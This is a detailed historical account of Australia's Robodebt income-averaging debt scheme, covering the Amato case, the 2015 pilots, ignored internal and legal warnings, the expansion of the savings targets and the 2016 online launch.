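DHS had sent its letters to an address she left in 2014, and she learned of the debt only in January 2019, after the government had taken her tax refund of $1,709.87. She went to court that June. On 9 July DHS finally used its powers to demand records from her employer and her bank. The employer responded within a week and the bank within two. DHS had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by almost $487 in others.

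In its written response to Amato's claim, the Commonwealth argued that officers could infer from her silence that she "did not dispute" the averaged figures. Her lawyers answered that her silence showed only that she had not contacted the department. One of the department's letters had come back marked "return to sender". The lawyers also relied on *Director-General of Social Services v Hangan*, a 1982 decision on an earlier version of the law. The judges in that case held that an official must determine that a debt exists before recovering it. If that is right, DHS could not presume a debt and wait for the recipient to disprove it.

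The Commonwealth conceded before the hearing, and on 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders agreed to by both sides. The court declared that the debt was "not validly made", that the seizure of the tax refund was invalid and that there was no basis for the penalty, according to The Guardian's *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge* (2019). Pro Bono Australia reports that eight days earlier, Centrelink had announced in an internal email that it would no longer assert debts based on averaged earnings.

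The parties had agreed on the orders, so the judge did not have to decide between competing arguments, and the orders formally concerned only Amato's debt. But the flaw was not unique to her case. If anything, DHS had treated her more carefully than the people it billed in 2016. Before it raised her debt, an officer had to search her file for an explanation and try twice to phone her. The 2016 process required neither step when someone failed to respond.

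## Pilots, larger savings targets and the July 2016 launch

In April 2015, within weeks of the ERC's approval, DHS officers started work on a manual pilot to test the assumptions behind the measure and help them write the software. On 24 April, Danny Scott, from the DHS compliance staff, asked Emma-Kate McGuirk, the director responsible for the income support means test, to approve the procedure. Staff would send people the tax data and wait for a reply. If none came, they would average the total over the employment period. In an email quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Scott wrote that DHS already did this as a last resort, but that using "this method upfront" would reduce red tape for employers.

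McGuirk answered a week later that she supported the plan, provided people could declare their earnings for each fortnight and "apportionment is the last resort". The two emails are hard to reconcile unless giving someone a chance to reply is taken to mean exhausting every other source. The project team's minutes of 4 May recorded support in principle but omitted the condition.

### What the pilot found

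In May and June 2015 DHS put 1,000 people through the process, and then another 1,600. About 60 per cent of them did not respond, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Officials had assumed a much lower proportion when they prepared the budget measure.

That is roughly 1,560 people out of 2,600. Under Scott's rules, staff would average the income of people who did not reply, so averaging was about to go from a last resort to the usual method. This need not have worried anyone thinking mainly about savings, because averaging had nearly always produced an apparent overpayment in the 2014 test. People who did not reply may well have saved the budget more than those who sent in payslips.

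The pilot could not show whether people would cope with the website, because DHS had not finished building it. Scott Britton, who headed the compliance branch, testified in 2025 that DHS found extensive problems before the launch but did not fix them. The software was late and deficient, the department's letters were badly designed and did not reach everyone, and many recipients could not deal with Centrelink online.

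The findings also came too late to affect the next stage. The manual programme began on 1 July 2015, the start date in the New Policy Proposal. Britton signed off the project's risk plan on 6 August, and Tenille Collins produced a draft of the pilot's final report later that month. Her draft clearly showed that the process involved averaging, but DHS does not appear to have shared it with DSS.

DHS staff drafted a brief on the results for their secretary, Kathryn Campbell. According to an email of 25 November, Mark Withnell, the general manager, had advised that it would not go to her. The Royal Commission considered two possible explanations, that Campbell had heard the results in person and preferred not to have them in writing, or that her staff were afraid to give her bad news. DHS kept the central rule. When Scott checked in March 2016 whether the original four points still stood, the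 department was still planning to apply the tax data to anyone who did not respond.

### A year of manual reviews

Until July 2016, officers worked through the matches themselves. The Attorney-General's Department says the scale of averaging increased dramatically under this programme, but does not give a number of cases.

Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer whose job was to apply the process, became concerned in 2015 that it did not gather all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with more senior managers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff on new programmes, along with specific testing focused on recipients.

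By May 2016 some of the debts had reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In one case the tribunal wanted DHS to obtain payslips from the employer. Angela Geerdink, who ran the DHS appeals branch, thought existing policy did not require this, but DSS officials told her the law allowed the tribunal to ask for them. The tribunal then overturned a Newstart debt in a decision that depended on the need for evidence from third parties. On 2 June a director in the appeals branch told the department's review officers about the decision and instructed them to keep following the current process.

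Geerdink warned that the tribunal's approach would be "problematic going forward", given the number of reviews and the savings DHS expected. She suggested that the tribunal might not know about the policy and that DSS should inform it. Nobody seems to have raised the possibility that the tribunal had read the law correctly.

Another tribunal member sided with the department on 22 June, finding averaging reasonable where there was no information about actual fortnightly earnings. The recipient apparently appealed again. In November, DHS lawyers recommended waiving the whole debt of $2,495, partly because defending it would cost more and partly because the appeal might raise "the PAYG process". Settling was sensible for a debt of that size, but it also meant the tribunal's second tier would not rule on the method in that case.

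### Warnings in the last months

Scott had found another fault in March 2016. If Centrelink's records and the tax data listed the same employer under different names, the system could add the tax figure to wages the person had already declared, counting the same pay twice and creating a debt. Colleagues had suggested deleting the unmatched employer records before loading the tax data. Scott asked Jason Ryman whether to leave the process as it was, since people who had not responded could still ask for a reassessment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no reply.

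After Britton described the new platform to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff in May, Nikki Quirke, an investigator there, noticed that DHS intended to charge the 10 per cent recovery fee automatically to anyone who did not make contact. On 8 June she asked whether DHS had legal advice that this would satisfy the exemption for people with a reasonable excuse. Ryman sought advice, and on 30 June Karishma Pettit, a DHS lawyer, answered that charging the fee automatically would not satisfy the exemption. DHS launched the system 11 days later with the automatic fee in place.

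### Savings measures after May 2015

Malcolm Turnbull became prime minister in September 2015, and Christian Porter replaced Morrison as Minister for Social Services on 21 September. Porter wanted the two departments to work together on compliance. DHS offered to extend income matching to two more years of tax data.

In November, after the ERC had asked for savings, DHS sent DSS an option paper for the mid-year budget update. It proposed extending the "successful compliance outcomes" of the existing project to another 780,000 people. The online system did not yet exist, and the pilot brief was stopped two weeks later. DHS expected $500 million to $1 billion in cash over four years and said the extension needed no change to law or policy.

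The government announced the extension in December as "Enhanced Welfare Payment Integrity – income data matching", which would review earnings from 2013–14 and 2014–15. It estimated savings of $1.3 billion over three years from July 2016, more than the top of DHS's cash range and over a shorter period. Some of the difference is probably due to accounting, because DHS had also estimated savings of more than $1 billion in "fiscal balance", which counts money when it becomes owing rather than when it is paid.

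The extension brought the planned total to about 1.65 million interventions, including the original 866,857, although many people may have appeared in both groups. The Royal Commission concluded that DHS had overestimated the number of debts and their average size, and that the scheme would never reach its promised savings.

According to Serena Wilson, the DSS deputy secretary, Murray Kimber asked her around this time whether DSS should raise concerns with the minister. She recalled answering that the government wanted to do it. DSS did not raise any concerns with the minister.

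In April 2016 DHS put forward five more proposals:

- another extension of employment income matching, covering 2015–16 to 2017–18
- an extension of matching for other kinds of income
- more checks on assets and investments
- enforcement of recipients' obligations
- wider use of tax refunds to recover debts

Judging by their titles, only the first proposal relied on matching employment income, though the last could help collect the debts it produced. Two of the three financial years in that first proposal had not yet begun. DHS had originally justified the project as a way to clear old discrepancies, but was now offering savings based on future wages and future mistakes.

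The Coalition took the income matching extension into the 2016 election campaign as one of its welfare compliance commitments. The government approved the resulting proposals and announced them in the December 2016 budget update as Better Management of the Social Welfare System. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the savings contributed significantly to the Coalition's plan for a balanced budget.

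### Budget rules and personal choices

In *Not my debt*, published by the Australian National University (ANU) in 2024, Jacob Priergaard argues that this sequence was normal, describing governments adding compliance policies in layers over decades as they continually sought savings and efficiency.

ANU's research summary, *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, traces the mechanism behind the scheme to the budget rules. The prime minister, treasurer and finance minister set priorities, and their departments then press the others to offset any new spending. A department responsible for policy can propose changing who receives a payment or how much. DHS only delivered services, so it could find money only by running its operations more cheaply or enforcing the existing rules more strictly. Data matching did both, and officials regarded it as the least harmful way to save.

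The record of the years just before Robodebt gives this theory some support. The federal auditor, ANAO, counted seven Centrelink fraud and compliance measures announced between 2012–13 and 2015–16 in its *Management of Selected Fraud Prevention and Compliance Budget Measures*. The events of November 2015 also fit the theory closely. The ERC wanted savings, and DHS responded by adding two years to an existing measure.

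The theory does less to explain why this layer was unlawful. Earlier governments faced similar budget rules, but their officials kept a person in the process to check the evidence. ANU acknowledges that automating everything from the calculation to the debt notice was new, and that institutional pressure neither made Robodebt inevitable nor excused breaking the law. Budget rules did not require Withnell to remove averaging from the description of the proposal, or DHS to keep charging a fee after its own lawyer advised against it.

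Other accounts put more weight on decisions of this kind. The *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published in November 2023, states that the scheme "was not an innocent mistake" and attributes its introduction, expansion and defence to three successive governments. The government that published the response had defeated the last of these at an election, so it had an interest in blaming its opponents. But the Royal Commission also criticised individual ministers and senior officials, while recognising that public servants were under pressure to find savings.

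Ministers had chances to learn more. A DHS paper prepared for Porter in February 2016 described the tax data as "the primary evidence rather than just a trigger". In April, Porter marked the DSS brief on DHS compliance as noted and the offer of an in-person briefing as "Not relevant". Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services that February, agreed that DHS should develop proposals to expand debt recovery. He also used the media to promote a crackdown, although the Royal Commission found he knew fraud was a very small part of the problem.

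It is harder to establish what senior DSS officials knew. In March 2016 Britton presented the system to a DSS forum, with slides that showed its use of averaging. The Royal Commission was satisfied that Wilson and Paul McBride were present. The National Anti-Corruption Commission doubted the minutes after another official, Mary McLarty, testified that both had left before the presentation to deal with an urgent request from the minister.

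Priergaard's argument and these accounts can both be right. The budget process gave DHS a reason to keep proposing compliance measures and made it hard to withdraw one, since someone would have had to find the savings elsewhere. Individuals still decided what to tell their colleagues and ministers. ANU concludes from these budget incentives that, unless the budget process changes, the Royal Commission's recommendations will not be enough to prevent a similar scheme.

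### From July to December 2016

DHS launched the online system on 11 July 2016. Sources that give September as the launch date are usually referring to the wider release. *Handling of personal information*, by the privacy regulator (OAIC), describes a limited rollout in July and a wider one in September.

Britton testified that he had resisted pressure from Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary, to release the system fully. While on leave in September, he learned that DHS had ended the trial and gone ahead with the full release. He started looking for another job and left the department in late November. His account, given nine years later, is favourable to him, but it is consistent with the two-stage release.

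Some frontline staff were already unhappy. On 23 August DHS released a recorded conversation in which Ryman and Collins assured staff that the department was not changing how it assessed income and that its lawyers had been involved "from day one". Less than eight weeks earlier, one of those lawyers had advised against the automatic fee.

Accounts of the launch often say that DHS sent 169,000 notices in the second half of 2016, and that the rate climbed to about 20,000 a week. At that rate, DHS was contacting as many people in a week as its officers had typically reviewed in a year. Both figures can be correct only if most of the notices went out after the September expansion. The total averages fewer than 7,000 a week over the 25 weeks from 11 July to the end of the year, but at the full rate DHS would have sent them all in eight or nine weeks.

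The total probably counts initial letters rather than debts. According to DHS, about 80 per cent of the letters from those months eventually led to a debt, which would mean roughly 135,000 debts, some raised after the year ended.

Complaints to the Ombudsman were high by October, and his office began tracking them as a separate issue. In November DHS set up its own procedure to identify complaints about the system. An internal report that month noted a pattern of tribunal appeals from the earlier reviews but did not treat it as a concern. The ATO also saw a spike in complaints and identified possible problems with how DHS was interpreting ATO data.

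The criticism became public on 6 December, when Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, issued a press release headed "Guilty until proven innocent" about complaints to his office. Complaints to the Ombudsman about Centrelink debts and data matching almost tripled that month, and on 20 December the Ombudsman's office gave DHS advance notice of an investigation. Campbell went on leave two days later. Her chief counsel and the department's most senior social security lawyer were also away over the holidays, and the people filling in for them had no specialist experience in social security law.

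By the end of the month the press was calling the scheme Robodebt and questioning whether averaging was accurate or lawful. On 6 January 2017 Barry Jackson, the acting secretary, asked for legal advice on the method. The Royal Commission found that DHS had never obtained legal advice on averaging as the scheme used it.
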